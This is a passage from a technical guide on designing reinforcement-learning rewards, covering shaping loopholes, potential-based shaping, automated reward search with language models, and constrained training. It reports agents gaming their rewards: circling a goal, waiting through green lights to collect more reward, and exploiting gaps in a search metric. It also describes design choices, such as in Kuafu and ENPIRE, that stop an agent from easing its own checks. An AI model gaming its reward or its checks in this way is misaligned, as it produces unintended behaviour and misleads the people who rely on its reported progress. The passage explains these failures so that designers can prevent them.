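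In the Lunar Lander study by Muslimani and colleagues, some participants chose plainly mistaken reward weights. One set the crash weight to +20, so the spacecraft earned reward for crashing. Two others rewarded it for moving away from the landing pad. None of these three rewards produced a landing on the pad. Two more participants chose weights with sensible signs, including penalties for crashing and rewards for landing safely, but their agents never landed on the pad either. The researchers trained agents with only one algorithm, so these two rewards could be invalid or could suit a different algorithm.

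### Bonuses that an agent can collect repeatedly

Adding rewards to guide learning is called reward shaping. It can easily make a reward invalid, because the agent may find a way to collect the same bonus again and again. Suppose an agent earns 5 for reaching a goal, which ends the episode, and a bonus of 1 for stepping onto a checkpoint. It can step off the checkpoint and back on, collecting the bonus every second step. With a discount factor of 0.9, this loop is worth:

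1 + 0.9² + 0.9⁴ + … = 1 / (1 − 0.81) = 5.26

With a high enough discount factor, collecting the bonus in a loop is worth more than reaching the goal, even if the agent could reach it immediately. With a discount factor of 0.8, the loop is worth only 2.78, and an agent next to the goal would finish the task. Whether the bonus ruins the task can therefore depend on the discount factor.

Klassen's (2016) lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, describe a well-known case from 1998. Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm rewarded an agent on a simulated bicycle for riding towards a goal but didn't penalise it for riding away. The agent rode in circles 20 to 50 metres in radius around its starting point.

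Jaeger and colleagues saw a similar loop with the Roach reward in 2025. A car standing at a red light received the full reward for correct speed. Lights in the simulator stay red for a long time and turn green only briefly, so some agents learned to wait through the green light and collect more reward during the next red one. In many training runs the agents eventually stopped doing this, but the final policies still approached green lights more slowly than usual.

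Giving a bonus only once prevents the loop. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026), which studies rewards written by language models, points out that a one-time bonus can still change which trajectory is best. Suppose the direct route to the goal takes three steps and is worth 5 × 0.9³ = 3.65. A detour that passes the checkpoint after one step and reaches the goal after four is worth 0.9 + 5 × 0.9⁴ = 4.18, so the agent takes the detour.

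Another solution is to give the bonus only when the agent succeeds at the main task. *QuarkMedSearch* (2026) describes a language model trained to search for medical information, with a small bonus for formatting its answers properly. When even incorrect answers could receive the bonus, the format score rose steadily while correctness fluctuated without improving. Both scores rose when the bonus was limited to correct answers. Like any sparse reward, though, such a bonus can't guide an agent that never succeeds.

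Jaeger and colleagues instead limited the total reward. The car can earn up to 100 points for completing the route, and it can earn the points for each part only once. Lesser infractions such as speeding reduce the points earned at that moment, while a collision ends the episode.

### Potential-based shaping

Potential-based shaping gives guidance on every step without changing the best policy. The designer chooses a potential, Φ, which gives each state a number for how promising it is. Moving from state s to state s′ then earns an extra reward:

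F = γ·Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), whose paper has the same title as Klassen's slides, proved that adding F leaves the best policy unchanged. The reason is that almost all the extra terms cancel. Over three steps, with the usual discounting, they are:

- Step 1: γ·Φ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)
- Step 2: γ²·Φ(s₂) − γ·Φ(s₁)
- Step 3: γ³·Φ(s₃) − γ²·Φ(s₂)

The first term of each line cancels the second term of the next, leaving γ³·Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀). If the episode ends in a state with zero potential, only −Φ(s₀) remains. If the episode never ends, the leftover first term approaches zero as long as the potential is bounded. In both cases, every trajectory from the same starting state gains or loses the same amount, so their ranking does not change.

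If the checkpoint in the example has a potential of 1 and the square next to it has a potential of 0, stepping onto the checkpoint earns 0.9 × 1 − 0 = 0.9, and stepping off earns 0.9 × 0 − 1 = −1. The second reward comes one step later, so it counts as −0.9, and the loop's total reward is 0. Ng and colleagues also proved that any other kind of added reward may change the best policy, unless the designer knows more about the task.

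The proof shows that potential-based shaping preserves the optimal policy of the original reward, even if that reward is bad. Participant 25's reward would still favour drinking forever under any potential. Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, stress that the final potential must be zero even when training cuts an episode off after a fixed number of steps. Otherwise the agent can gain reward just by being in a promising state when time runs out.

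The proof also doesn't guarantee faster learning. Wiewiora showed in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that this kind of shaping has the same effect on learning as adding the potential to the agent's initial estimates of return. How much the potential helps therefore depends on the estimates it is added to. Müller and Kudenko tried an ideal potential, the true value of every state, on a 25 by 25 grid. With initial estimates of 0 or 0.01 the agent learned quickly, but with −1 or 1 it still hadn't settled on a good policy after 100,000 training steps.

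Small improvements can earn a negative reward. With a discount factor of 0.99, moving from a potential of 100 to 100.5 earns 0.99 × 100.5 − 100 ≈ −0.5. The effect cancels out over the whole trajectory, but it can mislead an agent that has only begun to learn. Müller and Kudenko show that adding a suitable constant to the potential corrects for poor initial estimates in many tasks. But no constant can give every small change the right sign, and adding one can create misleading rewards at the end of an episode.

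In *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards for Learning Humanoid Locomotion* (2023), Jeon, Heim and colleagues found that potential-based rewards mainly made tuning easier when they trained a simulated humanoid to run. They added terms for upright posture, body height and leg position, either as ordinary rewards or in potential-based form. The potential-based terms sped up learning only slightly. But when the researchers varied the weight of each term from a tenth to ten times its tuned value, performance changed much less with the potential-based form. Large weights on the ordinary rewards made the robot hold the rewarded posture and run less well.

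Jeon and colleagues left the discount factor out of F because training was unstable with it. This gives up the guarantee, but the effect is small. With F = Φ(s′) − Φ(s), the terms no longer cancel completely, leaving the equivalent of an ordinary reward of (1 − γ)·Φ at each step. At their discount factor of 0.99, that is one hundredth of the original term, which helps explain why even a tenfold change in its weight did little harm.

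### Testing rewards for self-driving cars

Some invalid rewards are easy to detect without training anything. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* proposes eight checks and applies them to 19 publications on self-driving cars. A reward that fails any of the first four has a problem, while failing any of the other four is a warning.

| Check | Sign of trouble |
|---|---|
| Unsafe shaping | The reward includes hints about how to act, with no guarantee that they are harmless |
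| Order of preference | People agree that one trajectory is better, but the other has a higher return |
| Risk | The reward favours gambles that people would refuse |
| Loopholes | Trained agents repeat bad behaviour that earns reward |
| Missing terms | An outcome that matters has no effect on the reward |
| Redundant terms | Two terms measure the same outcome |
| Trial and error | The designer changed the reward to make agents perform better |
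| Incomplete description | The publication omits the discount factor, the length of a step or the rules for ending an episode |

At least 13 of the 19 publications used shaping, such as rewards for staying near the centre of the lane or penalties for changing lanes. A penalty for changing lanes discourages a car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving erratically. Eight of the ten publications studied in detail used shaping, and none of the eight separated the shaping terms from the reward for the task itself.

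The researchers checked each reward function's order of preference by comparing a car that stays parked with one that drives halfway to its destination and crashes. Nine of the ten reward functions allowed this comparison, and seven of those nine gave the crash a higher return.

The risk check asks how often a car could crash before staying parked became the better choice. If p is the share of trips that succeed, the break-even point is where:

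p·G(success) + (1 − p)·G(crash) = G(parked)

*Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* uses a toy example with returns of 10 for success, −50 for a crash and 0 for staying parked. Driving breaks even with staying parked when the probability of success is 5/6, or five successful trips for every crash. If a full trip is 10 kilometres and the crash happens halfway, this is one collision every 55 kilometres. The designer would have to set the return of a crash to about −1,000,000 to require a million kilometres between collisions.

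None of the nine driving rewards required a car to be safer than a drunk 16- or 17-year-old American. The most cautious one would have approved of a car that crashed about 2,000 times as often as the researchers' rough estimate for such a driver. (One of the nine was for a racing game, where this standard doesn't apply.)

Designers use small crash penalties because an untrained car crashes constantly, and a realistic penalty could teach it never to move. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* suggests starting from a better policy or raising the penalty gradually to its true value during training.

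Jaeger and colleagues kept their penalty small for the same reason. As they describe it, a collision subtracts 1 point and the full route earns 100, so a car that crashes halfway ends up with about 49 points and a parked car with none. That reward fails the parked-car test, although its best policy is the intended one, which is to complete the route without an infraction. That is enough if training comes close to finding that policy. If the trained policy still crashes, the reward is a misleading guide to whether the car should drive at all.

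Shi and Knox (2026), in *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions*, try to prevent such faults before anyone chooses a weight. The designer lists the goals of a task and keeps asking why each one matters. "Avoid traffic" becomes "minimise time" and "avoid tolls" becomes "minimise cost", so the goals describe outcomes instead of how to drive. The designer then maps which measurements cause which others, and an algorithm picks the set that takes the fewest resources to measure while covering them all without redundancy. The weights come from comparisons between trajectories, so nobody has to score individual states.

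The method still depends on finding good measurements. In one example, peak acceleration stands in for collisions, but a heavy car that hits a pedestrian may hardly slow down.

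## Automating the search for a reward

A project with enough computing power can automate much of the tuning loop. A program can search for good reward weights, or a language model can write the reward function and revise it after each round of training. The project can also train a single policy that takes the reward weights as an input, so people can adjust them later without retraining.

### Searching for good weights

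A weight search treats reward weights like any other training setting, such as the learning rate. Faust, Francis and Mehta (2019), in *Evolving Rewards to Automate Reinforcement Learning*, used this loop:

1. Choose a task metric and the signals that go into the reward.
2. Start training 100 policies in parallel, each with random weights.
3. When a policy finishes, run it 50 times and score it with the task metric.
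4. Use all the scores so far to choose new weights, and train another policy with them.
5. Stop after at most 1,000 policies and keep the best one.

The scores have to come from the task metric, because a search for the highest return would just inflate the weights.

For step 4, Faust and colleagues used Bayesian optimisation, which fits a statistical model to the scores so far. For any untried weights, the model gives a predicted score, μ, and a measure of its uncertainty, σ. A common rule is to try the weights with the highest value of:

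μ + κ·σ

κ controls how much the search explores. Suppose the model predicts a score of 70 with an uncertainty of 5 for a collision weight of 2, and a score of 60 with an uncertainty of 12 for a weight of 8, which is far from any weight tried so far. The search picks the weight with the highest sum of predicted score and κ times the uncertainty. With κ = 1 the sums are 75 and 72, so the next run uses a weight of 2. With κ = 2 they are 80 and 84, so the next run uses a weight of 8.

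Faust and colleagues tested the search on four simulated tasks with two training algorithms, SAC and PPO. They measured the distance travelled or, in a task about standing up, the height reached. The search beat the benchmark's hand-tuned rewards, but picking the best of 1,000 policies gives any method an advantage. A similar search over learning settings, such as the learning rate and the discount factor, is a fairer comparison. Searching over rewards did better than that on all four tasks with SAC, but on only two with PPO. The largest gain was for a humanoid trained with SAC, which travelled almost six times as far.

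*Learning Navigation Behaviors End-to-End with AutoRL* (Chiang, Faust and colleagues, 2018) had already used a population-based search to train a wheeled robot to drive around offices. The search method, CMA-ES, draws sets of reward weights from a bell-shaped distribution, then shifts and reshapes the distribution towards the sets that scored best. The reward for driving to a goal had six weights, so a grid with seven values for each would have taken 117,649 runs. The search used 1,000 runs of about 12 hours each, 100 at a time. Chiang and colleagues put the total at 12 days.

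In the training environment, the policy from the search scored 0.90 on the task metric and a hand-tuned policy scored 0.54. The gap was much smaller in three office buildings that neither policy had seen, where the robot reached its goal in 89% of attempts after the search and 86.5% after hand-tuning. On a second task, following a given path, the success rates were 98.7% after the search and 88.3% after hand-tuning. The search also improved how the robot moved. The hand-tuned policy kept switching between forward and reverse, although the robot's sensor couldn't detect obstacles behind it. Some of the gain may have come from a second search, which tuned the sizes of the neural networks.

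With the 15-minute recipe for humanoid walking, 1,000 runs would take only about ten days on one graphics card. That is still a lot for a team that could rank its signals instead, because Bukharin and colleagues measured a 5- to 15-fold gap in tuning iterations.

People still have to choose the signals and the metric, and a search will exploit any gap in the metric. In the driving task, the best weights gave about 16 for reaching the goal and subtracted only 0.12 for a collision. The metric counted arrivals, so a larger collision penalty would have raised the score only if it led to more arrivals. A failed search can therefore end with a high score and strange behaviour. When Faust and colleagues used the benchmark's standard reward as the metric for standing up, the humanoid repeatedly jumped and fell. When they used height instead, it rose steadily, but only to just above a kneeling position.

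Retraining with the winning weights from several new starting points shows how much of the best score was luck.

### Having a language model write the reward

A weight search can't add a missing term or change a badly chosen formula, but a language model can do both. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Eureka*, gave GPT-4 a description of a task and the part of the simulator's source code that lists what the reward can measure. Each round had four steps:

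1. GPT-4 writes 16 reward functions.
2. The system trains a policy with each one that runs without errors.
3. It scores the policies with a task metric and picks the best reward.
4. GPT-4 receives that reward's code, with a log of how the metric and each reward term changed during training, and writes 16 new versions.

A search lasted five rounds, or up to 80 training runs, and the researchers ran five searches per task. Writing 16 candidates per round makes it likely that at least one will run. If half of all candidates crashed, all 16 would crash in only about 1 in 65,000 rounds. The log in step 4 matters because a score alone doesn't show which term went wrong. When GPT-4 received only the metric, the average normalised score on one group of tasks fell by 28.6%.

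Eureka's rewards beat human-written ones on 83% of 29 simulated robot tasks. The training settings had been tuned for the human-written rewards, which put Eureka at a disadvantage. However, Eureka could try up to 400 rewards per task and chose the best one using the same metric as the comparison. On every task where the researchers tried it, starting Eureka from the human-written reward worked better than using that reward alone or having Eureka start from scratch. The researchers suggest that people are good at knowing which measurements matter but less good at combining them.

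Generated code can look more sensible than it is. In one of the examples that Ma, Liang and colleagues print, a robot hand has to turn an object, and GPT-4 adds a term named "angular velocity penalty". For speeds above 0.5, the term subtracts:

0.2 × e^(−5 × (speed − 0.5))

This penalty shrinks as the object spins faster, from 0.12 at a speed of 0.6 to about 0.001 at a speed of 1.5. If the object is already spinning too fast, spinning it even faster can therefore increase the reward. Someone who reads the formula can see this quickly, but it isn't clear from the penalty's name.

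Eureka needs a simulator that can train many policies quickly and a metric that captures what people want. If the metric leaves out something people care about, a policy can score well and still move badly. For a running humanoid, the researchers replaced the metric with a person's written comments on how it should move. The new policy ran a little more slowly, but a large majority of the 20 people who compared videos preferred it.

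### Designing a racing reward without a task metric

Many tasks have no metric that a program can calculate. In *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo*, Ma, Subramanian and colleagues (2025) trained agents for a racing game with only the goal to "win races while obeying standard motorsport racing rules and maintaining good sportsmanship". They compared these agents with GT Sophy, a superhuman racing agent with a reward that experts had refined over a long period.

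In each round, GPT-4o wrote ten reward functions, including their weights. A filter used a version of the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient to keep the five that agreed best with earlier judgements, and the system trained an agent with each. GPT-4.1 then compared every pair of agents using game data and up to three minutes of video, and the Bradley–Terry formula turned its ten choices into a ranking. One of the researchers watched the winner and wrote comments for the next round. After four rounds, the researchers trained a final agent for five times as long.

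The experiment included ten complete searches with this method and ten with each of two simpler versions. One simpler version wrote a single reward per round and trained an agent with it. The other replaced the person's comments with a language model's. Each final agent started last in races against 19 cars controlled by the game. An agent counted as valid if it spent no more time in collisions or off the track than the worst of five GT Sophy agents.

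| Version | Valid agents | Better average place than GT Sophy | Best agent's average distance to the leading car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 10 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 243 m |
| One reward per round | 8 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 269 m |
| No human comments | 3 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 320 m |

GT Sophy's average distance to the leading car was 318 metres. The human comments clearly made a difference, since without them most agents broke the limits on collisions or leaving the track. The evidence for training five rewards per round is weaker, because differences of ten valid agents to eight and three wins to one could easily be chance.

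The automated judge agreed with human judges on 74% of pairs, nearly as often as people agreed with each other (79%). With video alone, its agreement fell to 63%, so it relied heavily on the game data. The filter probably contributed little, because it needed about 100 earlier judgements to predict which agents the judge would prefer, and a search produced only 40, at ten per round.

The generated rewards had similar terms. All 200 that the researchers analysed covered progress, collisions and leaving the track, and 91% also covered smooth driving. Changing only the weights could make most of the rewards correlate almost perfectly with the reward from the best search, which suggests that GPT-4o's terms were usually good but its weights were less reliable.

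To test this, the researchers took the rewards from two searches that had ended badly, adjusted their weights to match the best reward on recorded driving, and trained new agents. One agent clearly improved, while the other finished in better positions but spent more time in collisions. Two cases are too few to show how often reweighting works, but the second shows that a near-perfect correlation with the best reward doesn't guarantee good driving. A correlation measured on ordinary driving may miss differences in rare events such as crashes.

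Reweighting in this way also requires a good reward to copy. A team without one could run a weight search on terms written by the language model, but it would need a metric or a judge to score the results.

The method saves expert time but uses a lot of computing. Fully training GT Sophy takes about ten days on one A100 graphics card and a dozen PlayStation 4 consoles. The 20 shorter runs in a search add up to four full trainings, or about 40 days on one such setup, before the final agent is trained. All the experiments used one car on one track. A single search was enough to produce an agent that raced in reverse and another that drifted around corners.

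### Agents that also test the task description

By 2026, researchers were giving language models more of the reward-related work. In *SUN*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) present Kuafu, a system in which GPT-5.5 turns an instruction and videos of the objects into a policy for a robot arm. For "open the drawer", Kuafu first writes a rule for success, such as how far the drawer must move, and freezes it. It then describes the task as a series of stages with geometric conditions, such as aligning the gripper with the handle.

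Before any reinforcement learning, a motion planner tries out this description in simulation. Kuafu accepts the description if the planner succeeds at least once and no attempt meets all the conditions while failing the frozen rule. Otherwise, the agent repairs it. In 45 trials, 29 descriptions passed at first, and repairs raised the total to 43. Writing and checking a description took about ten minutes of computing per task on average, far less than training a policy to test it.

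A neural network then learns to imitate the planner's successful attempts, and reinforcement learning trains small corrections to its movements. The reward weights come in at this point. In each stage, every condition has a cost c, which is zero when the robot meets it, and a weight w. The progress score is:

S = 1 − (w₁·c₁ + w₂·c₂ + …) / (w₁ + w₂ + …)

Suppose a gripper is at the right angle, with a penalty of 0, but still far from the handle, with a penalty of 1. With equal weights it scores 0.5, which may be enough for training to settle there. Giving distance three times the weight of the angle lowers the score to 0.25, so the robot has more to gain by approaching the handle. The robot receives reward only when it beats its best score so far in that stage, so it can't be rewarded repeatedly for the same progress.

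The agent sets the weights and follows the training results. If the success rate falls too far below its earlier peak, training stops and the agent revises the weights and the allowed size of the corrections. It can't change the task's stages, conditions or success rule, so it can't report progress by making the task easier.

Wang and colleagues tested the system on nine tasks, such as stacking cubes and hanging up a cup.

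| Method | Average success |
|---|---|
| Motion planner | 83.8% |
| Kuafu | 82.0% |
| Imitation, then corrections with a sparse reward | 35.7% |
| Imitation only | 24.8% |
| Eureka with GPT-5.5 | 12.9% |
| Kuafu's reward without imitation | 0.0% |

Kuafu used 123 GPU-hours for all nine tasks, and Eureka used 480. The difference can't be attributed to reward design alone, because Kuafu could learn from a planner that already solved most of the tasks, while Eureka started from scratch. Without the planner, Kuafu's reward never led to success. With the planner, replacing the sparse reward with Kuafu's raised success from 36% to 82%, which is better evidence that the reward helped. The main comparison doesn't include a version with fixed weights, so it doesn't show how much recalibration added. Eureka's success rate fell from 18% in training to 13% in the final test, which Wang and colleagues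 attribute to reward overfitting.

People still have to supply the library of geometric conditions and a good simulation. They should also check the success rule, because everything else depends on it. Failures are fairly easy to trace because the system reports which condition the robot didn't meet.

Even measuring success can be difficult on a real robot. In *ENPIRE* (Xiao, Xie and colleagues, 2026), coding agents built programs that detect success from cameras and other sensors. People recorded a few minutes of successful and failed attempts and set targets for precision (the share of reported successes that are real), recall (the share of real successes that are reported) and the time the detector may take. The agent wrote and improved the detector, but it couldn't train on the test examples or change how the system scored them.

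For fastening a zip tie, the agent used an existing image-segmentation model and adjusted the cropping and depth limits. The final detector used two camera angles to check whether the strap passed through the head, because a failure could look like a success from a single angle. It ran in under 150 milliseconds. For inserting a pin into a hole, another detector combined the camera image with the gripper's height and the force on it.

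The finished detector then gave a reward of 1 or 0 while agents improved the robot's policy without human help. Xiao and colleagues report success rates of 99% on tasks such as inserting pins and cutting a zip tie, although each attempt allowed up to eight tries. Using eight robots instead of one cut the time for pin insertion from more than an hour and a half to about 40 minutes, but language-model token use grew faster than the number of robots.

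A detector can be less reliable in training than on its test set. Suppose it detects every success but misclassifies 1% of failures as successes. On a test set with equal numbers of both, its precision is 99%. But if an untrained policy succeeds in only 20 of 1,000 attempts, the detector also rewards about 10 of the 980 failures, so about a third of the rewards are wrong. The policy may then learn to repeat the kinds of failure that get rewarded. Someone should therefore watch a sample of the rewarded attempts, especially early in training.

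### Choosing the weights after training

A single policy can also learn to work with many different reward weights. In *AMOR*, Alegre, Serifi and colleagues (2025) trained such policies to make a simulated humanoid and a two-legged robot imitate recorded human movements. The reward has seven terms, including ones for leg position, speed and smoothness. At the start of each training episode, the system draws seven random weights that add up to 1. The policy receives these weights along with the robot's state, so it learns which behaviour suits which weights.

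An ordinary training algorithm often uses a second network to predict the return. AMOR's second network predicts a separate return for each term, J₁ to J₇, and the algorithm combines them with the current episode's weights:

return = w₁·J₁ + w₂·J₂ + … + w₇·J₇

This works because the reward at every step is a weighted sum, so the return is a weighted sum too. After training, an engineer can change the weights while the robot is running and see the result immediately.

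Training took about five days on one RTX 4090 graphics card for each of the two bodies. Alegre and colleagues then spent about one day tuning the weights on the real robot for a double pirouette, a movement that an earlier controller with fixed weights couldn't perform. The robot needed a high weight on speed at the start, to build up enough rotation, and a higher weight on smoothness towards the end. Retraining for each of ten weight settings would have taken about 50 days.

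The actual saving is smaller than that figure, because a policy with fixed weights is easier to train than one that accepts weights. In a comparison with equal weights, the fixed-weight policy learned faster and earned a higher total reward, although the researchers expect the gap to shrink with longer training. If a fixed-weight policy takes two days to train and a policy that accepts weights takes five, the second approach saves time only when a team needs at least three settings. A team that already knows its weights would train for longer and get a slightly worse policy with the second approach.

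Being able to change the weights without retraining helps most when the right weights depend on something the simulator gets wrong. AMOR's real robot shook more than its simulated copy during a dance, and the engineers reduced the shaking by raising the weight on smoothness. With fixed weights, they would have had to train again.

Some tuning still comes before training. The seven terms differ in size, so the researchers scaled them by hand, partly following earlier work. Smoothness also combines four measurements, including torque and sudden changes in the robot's commands, under one adjustable weight. Changing their balance or adding a forgotten term would require a new training run. An engineer can detect a poorly trained policy by raising one weight. If the matching measurement hardly improves, the policy has not learned to use that weight.

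Software can choose the weights here too. Alegre and colleagues froze the trained policy and taught a second one to pick weights from moment to moment, rewarding it when the simulated humanoid's movements resembled the recordings. The average joint error was 9.6 degrees, slightly lower than the 10.0 degrees with equal weights. *Transporting Unsecured Stacked Payloads with a Quadrupedal Robot via Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a similar design for a four-legged robot that carries loose, stacked loads. Its weight adjuster acts less often than the policy that moves the legs, and a penalty discourages abrupt changes in the weights, which could make the robot unstable. The penalty is lower when the robot's commands or posture change rapidly, so that the weights can adapt in time. *Gain Tuning Is Not What You Need* (2025) instead adjusts the weights during training to keep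 a walking robot within set limits.

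## Replacing penalty weights with constraints

Many terms in a hand-weighted reward describe requirements that only need to be met to a certain level. A walking robot's feet shouldn't slip much and its motors should stay within their ratings, but once those requirements are met, there is little point in giving up speed for further improvement. A designer can remove such requirements from the reward and state each as a constraint, a limit that the robot's behaviour must respect. The training algorithm then finds penalty weights that keep the policy within the limits.

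### The constrained problem and its multipliers

The formal name for this setting is a constrained Markov decision process. Each constraint has a cost c, which builds up over a trajectory just as reward does, and a limit d. If J_R is the expected return and J₁, J₂ and so on are the expected costs, the problem is:

maximise J_R, subject to J₁ ≤ d₁, J₂ ≤ d₂, …

A policy is feasible if it stays within all the limits. The solution is the feasible policy with the highest return, even if an infeasible policy has a higher return.

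Ordinary training algorithms maximise a single number, so Roy and colleagues use the Lagrangian method, a standard way to combine an objective with its limits:

L = J_R − λ₁·(J₁ − d₁) − λ₂·(J₂ − d₂) − …

Each λ is a Lagrange multiplier, which can't go below zero. Training adjusts the policy to increase L and the multipliers to decrease it. When a policy exceeds a limit, J − d is positive, so raising the multiplier can lower L indefinitely. When the policy is within the limit, J − d is negative or zero, and a multiplier of zero makes L as small as possible. In the long run, training therefore selects the feasible policy with the highest return.

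While the multipliers stay fixed, the limits only add a constant to L. The policy then learns from an ordinary reward:

r − λ₁·c₁ − λ₂·c₂ − …

This is the familiar weighted sum with multipliers as penalty weights, except that nobody has to choose them. Raising λ₁ slightly changes L by −(J₁ − d₁) times the increase. To make L smaller, the algorithm moves λ₁ in the opposite direction, with a step size η:

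λ₁ ← max(0, λ₁ + η·(J₁ − d₁))

Suppose an agent may spend 1% of its time on forbidden terrain but spends 20% there. With a step size of 1, the multiplier rises by 0.20 − 0.01 = 0.19. If the agent's rate later falls to 0.5%, the multiplier drops by 0.005 at the next update, and the task regains a little weight. The multiplier can never fall by more than 0.01 per update, so undoing the 0.19 increase takes at least 19 updates.

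The delivery robot's safe trip A scored 7, and its trip B, which included a collision, scored 8 minus the collision weight. Suppose a multiplier replaces that weight, collisions are limited to 1% of trips, and the robot always takes the better-scoring trip. At first the multiplier is 0, every trip is a B, and each update adds 0.99. After two updates the multiplier is 1.98 and the robot switches to trip A. The multiplier then falls by 0.01 per update, and after 99 updates it is below 1 and the robot switches back. Over time the robot meets the 1% limit, but between any two updates it takes the same trip every time, even when that trip includes a collision.

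The best policy here takes trip B at random, one time in a hundred. Constrained problems can require a randomised policy like this one, but maximising an ordinary reward never does. Smaller steps and a policy that changes gradually reduce the swings in practice. The example also shows that if collisions increase the reward, the agent will have as many as the limit permits, so a designer should set the limit at a rate that would be acceptable in use.

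### Choosing a limit instead of a weight

Engineers can interpret a limit on its own. As Kim and colleagues point out, an engineer who wants a robot to lift its feet at least 10 centimetres can set the limit to 10 centimetres. But the engineer can't tell what a foot-clearance weight of 5 will do without knowing the other weights and training a policy.

A limit also stays valid when other parts of the reward change. If the designer halves the delivery robot's energy weight, they can keep a 1% limit on collisions because the multiplier settles around 1.5 instead of 1.

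Some limits are harder to choose. Few people could say how much squared torque a robot should use over an episode, with later steps counted for less. Roy and colleagues describe earlier work that had to train without constraints first to see what range the costs fell in. Their own method avoids this step by using only indicator costs, which are 1 when an event happens and 0 when it doesn't. The average of an indicator is a frequency, so the designer can write "in lava at most 1% of the time" and set the limit to 0.01.

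Energy use is harder to turn into a yes-or-no event. In *ECO*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained BRUCE, a child-sized humanoid robot, to walk with limits on energy use and asymmetry. The resulting policy used about 2.3 times less energy than one with an energy penalty in its reward, though a better penalty weight might have closed some of that gap. It used about 6 times less than a controller that plans movements from a model of the robot. Huang and colleagues still had to search for the right energy limit step by step, but they were adjusting one number instead of searching through every combination of weights. Each value is also in physical units, so the engineer can tell which way to move it.

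*Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) takes an older reward for natural human walking, whose four weights came from an extensive search, and restates the problem with constraints.

### Enforcing several limits at once

Roy and colleagues tested their method in 2022 in the same arena where their 343-run grid search had failed. The agent had to reach a goal under up to five limits:

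| Event | Limit (share of steps) |
|---|---|
| Not looking at the marker | 10% |
| Off the ground | 40% |
| In lava | 1% |
| Above the speed limit | 1% |
| Below the minimum energy level | 1% |

With any one of these limits, 3 million training steps were enough for the agent to reach the goal and stay within the limit. The limit on touching lava slowed learning most noticeably, while the limit on jumping made little difference.

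If an agent takes a long time to discover how to meet a limit, the multiplier keeps growing, and its penalty can eventually produce updates so large that learning breaks down. Roy and colleagues triggered this failure by giving an agent an impossible limit, never touching the ground, for 7.5 million steps, then a feasible one for another 2.5 million. With ordinary multipliers, the network that predicts future costs and rewards became very inaccurate, and the agent's performance collapsed.

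Their remedy is to normalise the multipliers so that they and the weight of the task always add up to 1. Each constraint has an adjustable number z, and its multiplier is:

λ₁ = e^z₁ / (e^a + e^z₁ + e^z₂ + …)

The constant a reserves a share of the weight for the task. With a and five z values all at 0, the task and each constraint get a weight of 1/6. If one z rises to 3, its constraint gets 0.80 and the task only 0.04. One constraint can still dominate, but the total can't grow without bound. Learning stayed stable in the experiment with the impossible limit.

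The same formula gives the task very little weight while the agent is struggling to meet several limits. When Roy and colleagues imposed all five limits at once and trained for 10 million steps, the agent respected them but never learned to reach the goal. It had settled on a trivial behaviour, and nearly any attempt to do more would have broken a limit.

They solved this by adding a success constraint, which required the agent to reach the goal in at least 99% of episodes. Failing at the task now raised a multiplier, just as standing in lava did. This was enough for the agent to learn the task and meet the limits, but success is a sparse signal. The final version, which they call a bootstrap constraint, therefore uses the success multiplier to strengthen the ordinary task reward, which also includes small rewards for getting closer to the goal. The task reward's weight becomes the larger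 of its normal share and the success multiplier. The agent learned much faster this way and met all its limits within the 10 million steps.

The method also worked on a far larger map with buildings, mountains and pads that launch the agent into the air. This took up to 50 million steps with four behavioural limits, including a 0.1% limit for lava. The required success rate was lower, at 80%.

The constrained agent trained for 10 million steps, but the grid search gave each policy only 3 million, so some of the policies that failed might have succeeded with the longer run. In *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Roy (2024) explains that constrained training takes longer because the weights have to adapt during training. In Roy's experience, designers save more time than this by going through fewer versions of the reward, and Roy recommends constraints as the default.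 This is a practitioner's judgement, because the experiments didn't measure how long designers took.

The multipliers also have their own update interval and learning rate. Roy and colleagues updated them every 2,000 steps with a learning rate of 0.03 in the arena, and at every step with a rate of 0.00005 on the large map. In early tests, frequent updates based on old data had made the multipliers overshoot. A new task may require tuning both settings, but adding requirements doesn't increase the number of settings.

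### Reusing the limits on other robots

The 2023 framework of Kim and colleagues has 11 constraints and three reward terms, for following speed commands, saving torque and moving smoothly. Six of the constraints limit how often something happens, such as the body touching the ground or a joint leaving its permitted range. The other five limit averages, such as a foot's average speed while it is on the ground.

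Kim and colleagues use a logarithmic barrier instead of Lagrange multipliers. The training objective is:

J_R + (1/t)·[log(d₁ − J₁) + log(d₂ − J₂) + …]

The logarithm falls steeply as a cost approaches its limit. Its slope, which acts as the penalty weight, is 1/(t × gap), where the gap is the distance between the cost and its limit. With the paper's setting of t = 100, a gap of 1 gives a weight of 0.01, and a gap of 0.01 gives a weight of 1. A constraint that the robot easily meets therefore has almost no effect, so the engineer can leave all 11 constraints in place for every robot.

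The logarithm is undefined when a cost exceeds its limit, as it does for most untrained policies. The algorithm therefore uses a temporary limit just above the current cost and lowers it as the policy improves. For example, if the body touches the ground on 32% of steps and the limit is 2.5%, training starts with a temporary limit of about 32.05%.

The simple trotting robot that took nine passes with hand-set weights needed three with constraints:

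| Pass | Limit added | Speed reward | Body contact | Foot slip | Gait error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | none | 0.94 | 0.32 | 1.10 | 0.50 |
| 1 | body contact, 0.025 | 0.96 | 0.00 | 1.44 | 0.51 |
| 2 | foot slip, 0.1 m/s | 0.95 | 0.00 | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| 3 | gait error, 0.025 | 0.92 | 0.00 | 0.09 | 0.02 |

Slippage rose again in the last pass, as it had with hand-set weights, but the limit stopped it at 0.09. The final speed reward was higher than the 0.87 from hand-tuning. The engineer happened to choose a workable limit every time, so three passes is the fewest possible for three problems.

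Kim and colleagues then trained walking controllers for seven simulated robots, six with four legs and one with two, weighing from 11 to 135 kilograms. They used the same weights for following commands and moving smoothly on every robot. They changed only the torque weight, from 0.001 for the two-legged Atlas to 0.03 for the small Mini-cheetah, in addition to an automatic correction for mass. The engineers still had to watch how each robot moved and adjust the reward, but they had only one weight to adjust.

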